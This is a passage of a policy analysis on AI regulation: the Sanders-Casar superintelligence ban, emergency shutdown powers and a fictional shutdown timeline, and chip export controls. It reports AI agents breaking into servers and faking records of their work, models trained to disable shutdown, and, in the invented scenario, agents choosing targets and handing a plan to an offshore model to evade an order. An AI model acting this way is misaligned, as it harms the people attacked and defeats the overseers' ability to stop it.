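The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The EU uses the same threshold, which is a tenth of the threshold in another Senate bill, S. 2938, which Congress Docket summarises. At 2025 rents for H100 chips, a run of that size costs roughly $14 million to $21 million, so the pause would affect almost only well-funded companies. It would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

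The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face dissolution, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

### Three test cases

Whether a frontier model of late 2026 already counts as superintelligent depends on whom regulators compare it with. The best models beat an average adult at most reading, reasoning and writing tasks, but they do not beat the best specialist in every field. Someone would also have to list the tasks before anyone could judge what counts as "most" of them. Under the sponsors' earlier wording, which required only that a model match humans across a broad range of tasks, a company would struggle to argue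 that its best model fell short.

Whether a model has the precursor traits is less open to dispute. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and some of them faked records of their work. Anthropic's model writes most of the company's code. A leading model therefore has at least one of the six traits and probably several.

An open-weight model raises a different problem, because anyone who downloads it possesses it. Suppose a programmer keeps a copy of DeepSeek-V3 on a hard drive. The pause would not apply, since the model took only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. But the precursor ban depends on what a system can do, regardless of training compute. Even if the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. In 2023 researchers did this to the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200. If a system counts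 as dangerous whenever it can easily be made dangerous, refusals give an open model almost no legal protection.

American prosecutors could reach the programmer but not the developer in Hangzhou. The department could make her delete her copy, but every other copy in the world would remain. Supporters of the bill could fairly reply that this is a reason to stop such models before anyone publishes them, but it is a weak justification for threatening people who downloaded one while that was legal.

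The third case is a university experiment in which a researcher rewards a small open model for disabling its shutdown script, in order to test a method of training that behaviour away. The model is far too weak to endanger anyone, and supporters of a pause want more safety research of this kind. But the researcher has deliberately given the model one of the capabilities that the department is supposed to remove, and the model may also deceive people or alter its own functions. Sanders and Casar's summary makes no exception for research. The researcher also cannot claim that the trait was unintended, as a company could if it found a forbidden trait in its model after training.

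### Would it criminalise today's AI?

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the models that leading companies have already built. Its best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which stated that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", nearly the wording of the first precursor trait. Reason also cites a METR estimate, published on 5 November, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Reason acknowledges that it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill covers a system that automates the research, regardless of speed.

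Defenders of the bill could argue for a narrower reading, in which a system automates AI research only when it does the whole job without people, which no model yet does. American courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favour, which would help their case. But the words "or greatly accelerate" would have no purpose if only complete automation counted.

The other is that the six traits are only warning signs. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary lists a system's ability to change its own functions as a sign to watch for, which sounds like an instruction to regulators. But Casar described the list to reporters as a ban, and the passages Reason quotes support him. The phrase "could lead to" doesn't help much either, because it most naturally means that Congress has already decided these six traits could. Otherwise a judge would have to decide for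 each system. Pluribus, a poker program that researchers trained in 2019 with about $150 of rented computing, deceives humans whenever it bluffs. No one would prosecute its makers, but they would have to rely on prosecutors' good sense.

So Reason is right about the text, but its broader complaint, that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, is weaker. Federal law forbids unregistered laboratories to keep anthrax even if nobody has fallen ill. If a technology might do irreversible harm, waiting for the harm makes little sense. The comparison is imperfect, because a technician can test a vial for anthrax but there is no agreed test for whether an AI system could greatly accelerate research. The anthrax rules also let registered laboratories study the bacterium. A similar exception for AI would protect the university experiment and do little to undermine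 the bill's purpose.

Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Most medical software would escape the ban, but the weapons trait could cover some of the most useful programs. In 2022 the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that it had set its drug-discovery model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within six hours the model had generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The ability to predict toxicity can also help chemists avoid it, but the bill bans that ability however the owner uses the program.

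### Prison and dissolution

Sanders and Casar compare their 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Making an atomic weapon without authority carries a comparable term of at least 25 years, but that crime requires a person to act knowingly. Reason points out that the Sanders-Casar bill also punishes recklessness, which usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about.

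Developers of frontier models often discover what a model can do only after training it, but they all know beforehand that it might turn out to be good at hacking or AI research. A prosecutor could therefore call almost any large training run reckless, and an engineer would have trouble knowing in advance which runs were legal. Supporters might welcome that, since an executive who publicly puts the chance of human extinction at one in ten and keeps training models is behaving recklessly in the ordinary sense of the word.

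The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish anyone for building a model before the law took effect, but not for keeping it afterwards. In 1925 the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against possessing liquor, even for an owner who had bought it legally. Companies and hobbyists would need time to delete or alter their models, or a clause exempting existing ones.

Dissolving a company is hard to undo. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. Three years later the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. A company accused under the Sanders-Casar bill would need a full appeal before it was dissolved, especially while nobody agrees on what the forbidden traits mean.

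### The case for a ban

If AI industry leaders admit that they are losing control, Sanders told reporters, letting them build more advanced systems is irresponsible. He fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, as well as damage to democracy and the financial system. Casar added that companies in other industries do not get to set safety rules according to their own tolerance for risk.

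The best argument for forcing companies to stop is that several of these leaders say they would slow down if others did too. When Sanders proposed an earlier AI bill in March, his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quoted Musk as saying he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, and Amodei as saying he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries did the same. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, but a law stops every American company on the same day.

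Some people whose work the bill would stop support it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thinks the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" if development continues on its current path. Both know the technology well, and supporting a ban on their employers' plans does not help their careers. But they are quoted on superintelligence, the part of the bill that covers the fewest systems today, and neither is quoted defending the precursor list.

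Other people who take the danger seriously declined to support the Act. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has wanted a federal AI agency since at least 2023 and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. Marcus (2026) nevertheless opposed the plan in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on the day the sponsors announced it, because the ban would be permanent and the United States would act alone.

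### How long the pause could last

Marcus's worry about acting alone becomes more serious the longer the pause lasts, and the bill sets no limit on its length. Building a new federal regulator is slow. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. If the AI department moved at that speed, the pause would last two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect an American pause without China to gain far less time than that, about six months. Without new American models to copy, Chinese developers might also slow somewhat, but probably not for two years.

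The bill directs the government to seek a worldwide ban through agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls, but the domestic pause would begin regardless. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement.

"Fully staffed" is also a bad exit condition because it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. A president who supported the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and senators could do the same by refusing to confirm nominees. If the president opposed the pause, he or she could fill the posts quickly and issue minimal rules.

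Even after the pause, a charter might not help a company much, because the ban on precursor traits is separate. The company would apparently have to produce a frontier model that could not greatly accelerate AI research, which means it would have to be bad at programming. The "temporary" pause could therefore become permanent for general-purpose frontier models.

### Prospects and the narrower bill

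Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The bill will expire on 3 January 2027, when that Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but Trump, who calls AI a race that the United States must win, could veto it. Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again demanded a pause and a ban.

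Casar has since turned to a narrower bill. In November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress. He thought it might win some Republican votes. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, but Reason notes that the September bill uses the term only once and never defines it. If the skinny bill kept the first precursor trait and dropped the other five, it would still forbid the coding tools that every leading company uses.

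A better version would regulate what companies do rather than what models are capable of. It could forbid a company to let AI systems choose, run and judge the experiments that produce their successor without human approval at each stage. A hobbyist with a capable model on a laptop would then break no law, and neither would a university that used one to write code. Inspectors would have to look inside a handful of companies. It would be hard to say how closely a person must examine a proposal for the approval to count, but that is a narrower question than whether a system exceeds human cognition. (Anthropic's proposal for a waiting period, which a later section covers, also applies to the companies' conduct.)

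### What polls about a pause measure

The sponsors can claim public support for caution, but support varies with the question. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a pause on certain kinds of AI research in April 2023, soon after the FLI letter, 51% were in favour and 25% against. YouGov found support of between 58% and 61% that spring, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the gap.

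The 64% in FLI's 2025 poll who wanted to hold back superhuman AI included both people who thought it should wait until it was proven safe and controllable and people who thought nobody should ever develop it. Only the second group clearly supports a permanent ban. None of these polls included questions about prison terms or about banning traits that chatbots already have. The polls are reasonable evidence that a pause would be popular at first, but not that people would still support it after two years without a better model.

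### Halting construction instead

In March 2026, Sanders had proposed a different approach with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. Their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed a law to safeguard the public from AI. The sponsors' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes both FLI appeals among the reasons for the bill. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, which would make it harder for companies to build abroad instead.

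This is much easier to enforce, because officials can see a building site and close it without defining superintelligence. Nobody would go to prison for downloading a model or training one to resist shutdown. The idea also appeals to people who care little about extinction. Fortune cites a poll showing that Americans have become more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the past year, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Bannon have both campaigned against data centers.

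But a construction ban is a blunt way to prevent superintelligence. It would slow the growth of computing power, yet existing data centers could keep training larger frontier models, since even a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only a tiny share of the AI chips already in use. The shortage would also raise costs for hospitals and small firms that only want to run existing models, and frontier companies could outbid them for the remaining capacity.

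The moratorium would end only when Congress passed another law, so a divided Congress could leave it in place for years. The length of the pause in the September bill would instead depend mainly on how quickly the president and the Senate filled positions in a new department.

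## Emergency shutdown powers in California, Congress and the EU

An emergency shutdown power applies to one company's model that is doing serious harm or is about to. It is narrower than the Sanders-Casar bill, which would stop a whole class of work before anything went wrong. California's governor and a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives proposed such a power in November 2026, and the European Commission already has a slower version.

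### What gets switched off

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares an AI kill switch with the safety systems that halt a process at a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. Engineers there have agreed on what should trip the system, such as the pressure in a vessel, and on what state the plant should be left in. Nobody has agreed on either for AI. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a switch for AI is more "an aspiration than a reality".

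A shutdown order could mean several quite different things.

| Order | What stops | What carries on | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Further training | Saved versions of the unfinished model, which the company can still run | Yes, from the last saved version |
| Cut off customers | Outside use, including customers' agents | Use inside the company, and any software that agents have already installed elsewhere | Yes, quickly |
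| Delete the weights | Use of the deleted copies | Stolen, published or forgotten copies | No, unless it trains the model again |
| Close a data center | Everything in the building, including other customers' work | The same model in other buildings | Yes, though restarting takes longer |

Stopping a training run does the least damage. Developers save the weights regularly in case chips fail, so a halt loses only the work since the last save, and no customer depends on an unfinished model.

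Cutting off customers also stops their agents, because an agent has to call the model for each decision. But programs an agent has left on other people's machines keep running. Switching off the model in July would not have removed the code that OpenAI's agents had put on Hugging Face's servers. Cutting off customers would not have stopped the attack either, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

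Deleting the weights is usually a bad idea in an emergency, because it destroys evidence that investigators need and officials can't confirm that no copy survives. An order to lock the weights in offline storage would give nearly the same protection and leave room to correct a mistake.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system. Officials might not know which building it was in. On-site backup power also kept data centers running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, but they call it a weak backstop even then. If a company refuses to act, they expect that officials would realistically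 have to go through the courts. They criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

None of these orders reaches a copy that the company doesn't control. If a developer has published the weights, websites can remove the download and cloud companies can close the accounts of people running the model, but copies on private computers and foreign servers remain. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable"), while a global one is almost impossible. He thought local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far.

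Nitzberg suggested designing data-center chips to stop unless they received a message from the authorities every minute. This could stop even a stolen model if it ran on such chips. It is also the most extreme form of the offline licensing discussed earlier, since a fault in the signal could shut down the computers of every hospital and newspaper that used the same hardware.

### The customers who depend on a model

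On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights over the following days and hospitals postponed operations.

Losing an AI model would usually be less severe than losing the computer. A doctor whose note-taking software stops can type the notes, and a firm whose chatbot stops can answer the phone if it still has the staff. Interrupting an agent is worse, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable, and the staff may not know what it had already done.

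A shutdown order could hurt security teams most, because they use frontier models to find and repair software flaws. An order that stops a model because criminals are using it in attacks also takes it away from the people defending against those attacks. If the criminals have their own copy, the order helps them, because they can keep using the model after the defenders lose access.

An official can limit this damage by stopping only the dangerous function, such as agents' access to outside tools, or by moving customers to an older model. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that a kill switch is "an ecosystem of actions" for stopping, isolating and safely degrading a system. These measures work only if the company has prepared them and its customers have rehearsed losing the model.

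Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) that a mandatory switch would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent. That is hard to accept if the law only requires a company to be able to stop its own servers, which it needs to do anyway. The argument is much stronger against a remote switch that officials operate, because a hostile state that broke into it could turn off a large part of the economy when it chose.

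### Four texts compared

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | EU AI Act, Article 93 | California recommendations (18 November 2026) | SAFE AI Act (outlined 19 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan, or a violation that leads to a lawsuit | A breach of the Act, or serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | An emergency in which the company refuses to contain its system | "Serious and immediate danger" |
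| Who decides | The developer, or a judge at the attorney general's request | The European Commission | The state | The Commerce Secretary |
| Speed | "Promptly" | Normally at least ten working days to respond; faster if urgent | Immediate | Emergency orders, available almost as soon as the law takes effect |
| Appeal | Ordinary court proceedings | EU courts; the measure stands unless a judge suspends it | A bill would have to set the terms | Sponsors promise "due process" |
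| Duration | Set by the developer or the judge | No fixed limit | A bill would have to set the limit | Sponsors' announcement sets no limit |

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and use of the model and versions derived from it, but only those the developer controlled. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, added that limit after developers of open models objected that they couldn't switch off other people's copies. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

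The bill's "kill switch" provision required developers to be able to shut down their models. No official could order a shutdown directly, but the attorney general could sue, and a judge could then issue an injunction. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. According to a California State Assembly analysis of a later bill, he also wrote in his veto message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

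Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. But a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's definitions, withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new users, while a recall also takes it back from existing users or disables it. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026, though models already on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply.

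The Commission can evaluate the model itself, sometimes after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can then hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company may avoid an order by offering binding commitments. These steps protect companies well, but they suit a defective product better than an attack in progress, such as the July break-in, which lasted three days. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that companies put on the EU market, so Article 93 would have been little use against the unreleased research model behind most of that attack.

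After the attack became public, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which asked for advice on a "kill switch" that independent organisations would test continually. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) pointed out that this revived part of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which go further than SB 1047. Companies would have to prepare verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown. The Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that the order would apply when a company refuses to contain its system. None of the recommendations has become law. Legislators can introduce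 bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

Refusal is a sensible trigger in that it lets the people who know the model act before officials do. But a company can cause just as much harm by acting too slowly or by sincerely believing it has already solved the problem. The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Neither change would have stopped the July attack, which OpenAI noticed only after it was over.

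Unlike an emergency shutdown, the proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would limit ordinary research for as long as it stayed in place. The governor's announcement describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". No company has gone that far, so a cap defined that way would not restrict anyone yet. The Lost Coast Outpost describes limits on "the use of AI to design AI", which could cover ordinary coding tools. Companies would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That would give legislators a way to measure automation, though a company could use very little computing power for it and still leave the important decisions to its models.

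The federal proposal comes from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Targeted News Service dates the release of a discussion draft to 2 December.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how quickly a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of its research. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight requirement would allow the center to ban fully automated AI development.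 This approach comes close to regulating companies' conduct rather than their models' capabilities, which avoids the worst problem with the Sanders-Casar list of forbidden traits.

Its timetable is odd, though, because the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If the evaluators also start late, the government could stop a model long before it had anyone inside the company to advise whether it should. Congress could fix this by having a small group of evaluators start first.

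Two other bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model is released. Blocking a release is easier to justify than shutting a model down because no hospital or business depends on the model yet.

### Who decides, and when

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), object that lawmakers want kill switches without having settled who would use them, what they would turn off, or when their use would be justified. The proposals do differ on who would decide. The SAFE AI Act would give the decision to the Commerce Secretary, while the AI Kill Switch Act, an earlier bipartisan bill, would give it to the Department of Homeland Security (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). California wants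 the state to hold this power.

Each choice has a drawback. A president can dismiss either federal secretary, so both would find it hard to refuse an improper request. A California official would answer only to Californians, but an order to a company in San Francisco could cut off patients in Ohio from its AI. None of the three main federal bills overrides stronger state laws, so a company might also face conflicting state and federal orders. A regulator whose head the president could not easily dismiss would be more independent, though Congress would need time to create one.

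It is harder to judge when a danger is "immediate". Suppose a company finds that its model can break into banks' computer systems but has no evidence that the model has tried. The danger is serious, but whether it is immediate depends on how soon someone might use the ability. If officials wait until the model has copied itself to another country, an order to the company will no longer stop it.

The main reply to Klaassen and Frazier is that emergency powers exist because proof often arrives too late, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Two days after the second crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration still said it saw no basis for grounding the plane. It grounded the plane the next day, when new data showed similarities between the two flights. Many other countries had already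 done so.

Companies can't be relied on to act earlier. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives "are just not aligned to use a kill switch", because a shutdown costs a company money and sets it back against its rivals. In June OpenAI staff looked at a flagged run and let it continue.

However, the reply doesn't justify every kind of order. The grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months, and passengers could fly on other planes. An order that is short, narrow and easy to reverse should require less evidence. A strong suspicion could justify stopping a training run for three days, but an order to delete a model used by millions of people should require something close to a trial.

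The Food and Drug Administration already has a similar power over food plants. It can suspend a plant's registration, which keeps its products off the market, if there is a reasonable probability that they will cause serious illness or death. It must offer the owner a hearing within two business days. An AI law could copy that deadline, though a judge or hearing officer would find it much harder to test a model than to test food.

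### One order, hour by hour

Suppose Congress has passed a law like the SAFE AI Act and added a 72-hour limit on emergency orders. What follows is invented.

At hour 0, a water utility in Ohio finds an intruder in its control system. By hour 3, five more utilities have reported the same thing. Rented cloud computers are sending thousands of slightly different commands an hour, which suggests an AI agent.

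At hour 4, the cloud company traces the computers to customers of a frontier developer. Only the developer can match the attacks with its model's transcripts. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access like an employee's, could check the transcripts at once. Without one, officials must take the developer's word for what they contain. Officials urgently need to know whether criminals are directing the agents or the agents are choosing targets themselves, because closing a few accounts might be enough only if criminals are directing them.

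By hour 6, the developer has closed 40 accounts and declared the problem contained. Under California's recommendations, the state would have to wait because the developer has not refused to do anything. At hour 8, a seventh utility reports an intruder. A person or an AI agent has opened new accounts with stolen payment details.

At hour 9, the Commerce Secretary orders the developer to block the model's access to outside tools for every customer and to preserve its weights and records. She leaves the chat service running, so doctors and students can still ask it questions. A complete shutdown would be safer if the model had found another way out, but she has no evidence of that.

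The developer's engineers carry out the order by hour 10, and the agents stop. The utilities will need days to remove the programs the agents installed, which keep running. Thousands of companies with no connection to the attack also lose the agents that process their orders or pay their suppliers.

At hour 14, the developer asks a federal judge to suspend the order. Its lawyers say better checks on new accounts would have been enough. The government offers a sealed summary of the attacks. The judge has no expert of her own, and people in seven towns are worried about their water, so she lets the order stand and sets a hearing for hour 40.

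At hour 20, investigators discover that one of the attacks has continued. Before the agents stopped, one of them had passed its plan to an openly released model on a server abroad, where the order doesn't apply. The government has to ask the foreign police or the hosting company for help, and neither is required to act quickly.

At the hearing, the transcripts show that criminals chose the first utility and the agents chose the others. The developer demonstrates a repair, but the evaluator still reproduces the attack in three of 50 attempts. The judge restores tool access for established businesses whose identity the developer has checked and leaves the rest of the order in place. California's proposed deadline for reporting the incident has still not passed.

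The order expires at hour 81, three days after the Secretary issued it, unless she persuades the judge to extend it. By then both sides have had time to test the repair, so assurances from either are no longer enough.

The judge in this story could have kept a mistaken order from lasting for weeks, but not from doing damage between hours 10 and 14. The transcripts mattered most, so a law that gives officials the power to order a shutdown but no access to the evidence would probably lead to both late and mistaken orders.

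### Shutting down a service people use to speak

A government could also use a shutdown power to punish a company. The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has already barred its contractors from using Anthropic's technology in military work by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. An emergency order could do far more damage, because it could cut off every customer at once. An official might not even need to issue one, since a private warning could persuade a company to drop a lawsuit or change how its chatbot answers questions about the president.

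Frontier models are particularly exposed to this because people use the same model to write software, draft newspaper articles, translate leaflets and argue about politics. A shutdown order issued in good faith to prevent hacking may stop all of these uses, and an official who objects to the political uses can cite hacking as a pretext.

Two US Supreme Court cases show how a judge might decide whether a shutdown order is constitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the court struck down a law that let officials shut a newspaper as a public nuisance because of what it printed. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it allowed officials to close a bookshop used for prostitution, because the closure was aimed at the prostitution rather than the books. An order to stop a model from attacking water utilities looks like the bookshop case, while an order to stop one from spreading "dangerous misinformation"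 looks much more like the newspaper case.

A statute could make that distinction explicit by limiting emergency orders to named harms, such as break-ins, physical injury and help with weapons, and excluding harm that would come only from people believing what a model tells them. It could also require the official to use the narrowest order that would work. A company could then object if the government closed a whole chat service when blocking a few tools would have been enough. These limits might delay action against a model that manipulates people on a large scale, but leaving them out would let officials treat political persuasion as an emergency.

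The 72-hour limit would help less. If a government shut down a popular chatbot on the Sunday before a Tuesday election, the order would lapse on Wednesday, after the vote. An order that shuts down a service people use for speech therefore needs a hearing within hours, even on a weekend.

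## Export controls on chips and models

Since October 2022, American export controls have restricted who can build frontier models, though no government has yet used an emergency power to switch one off. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides who may sell controlled chips abroad. Depending on the buyer, it either reviews licence applications case by case or applies a presumption of denial, which nearly always leads to refusal.

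### What the rules count

The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both, so the company offered Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, which had slower connections but did AI calculations about as fast as the originals. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of connection speed, and Nvidia could no longer sell the H800 to China without a licence.

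The rules now rely mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since 2023, a chip has needed a licence for export to China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at a lower TPP if its performance is high for its area. The area test stops companies from selling several small chips that together do the work of a large one.

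The limit of 4,800 also covered a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which scores about 5,300 and cost $1,599 at launch. Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. As consumer hardware improves, a fixed limit will cover more of it.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The United States controls their export through its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that companies make abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the US government can forbid a Taiwanese company from supplying a Chinese one. It did so in 2020, when TSMC had to stop making chips for Huawei.

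Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to keep China from replacing those chips with its own. They depend on allies, especially the Netherlands, which has never let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) claimed US authority over more foreign-made equipment and introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. The 2022 rule had also required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some engineers had to leave their jobs.

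### From worldwide quotas to case-by-case sales

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to extend the controls worldwide. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have let 18 close allies buy chips with few restrictions. More than 100 other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, would each have had a quota of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, would have remained barred from buying them.

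The AI Diffusion Rule also required licences to export the weights of closed models, whose weights are private, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Published weights were exempt, and so were those of any closed model weaker than the best open one.

After the industry and allies protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It then loosened the controls on exports to China. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case whether China may buy chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, qualifies for this review, but the newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.

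The seller must show that exports to China won't delay any American order and won't exceed half the number of the same chip shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

Nvidia also pays a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this tariff is a tax on imports. It raises money, a goal unrelated to slowing China or making AI safer.

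Licence applications are normally confidential. In November 2026 Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish the records, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the records showed the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

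Far fewer arrived, mainly because the Chinese government wants companies to buy Chinese chips and licenses H200 imports itself. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the first deliveries had gone to ByteDance and Tencent, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each and around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter ending 25 October and was no longer shipping them. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000, so either most of the Hong Kong stock dates from earlier sales or one of the figures is wrong.

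A company with only 10,000 H200s can train a model using 10²⁵ FLOP of compute in about a month. A licensing policy that allows a company that many chips does not stop it from training large models, though American companies have many times more.

### The rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The bureau already required a licence to sell the chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and confirmed this in May 2026 (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). But a Malaysian data center with no Chinese owner could buy chips and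 serve Chinese customers.

The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence if the exporter knows that a data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing to a company based in China or another embargoed country. A data center that takes on such a customer later also needs a licence, and data centers that already had such customers have 90 days to get one. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips to run their recommendation systems.

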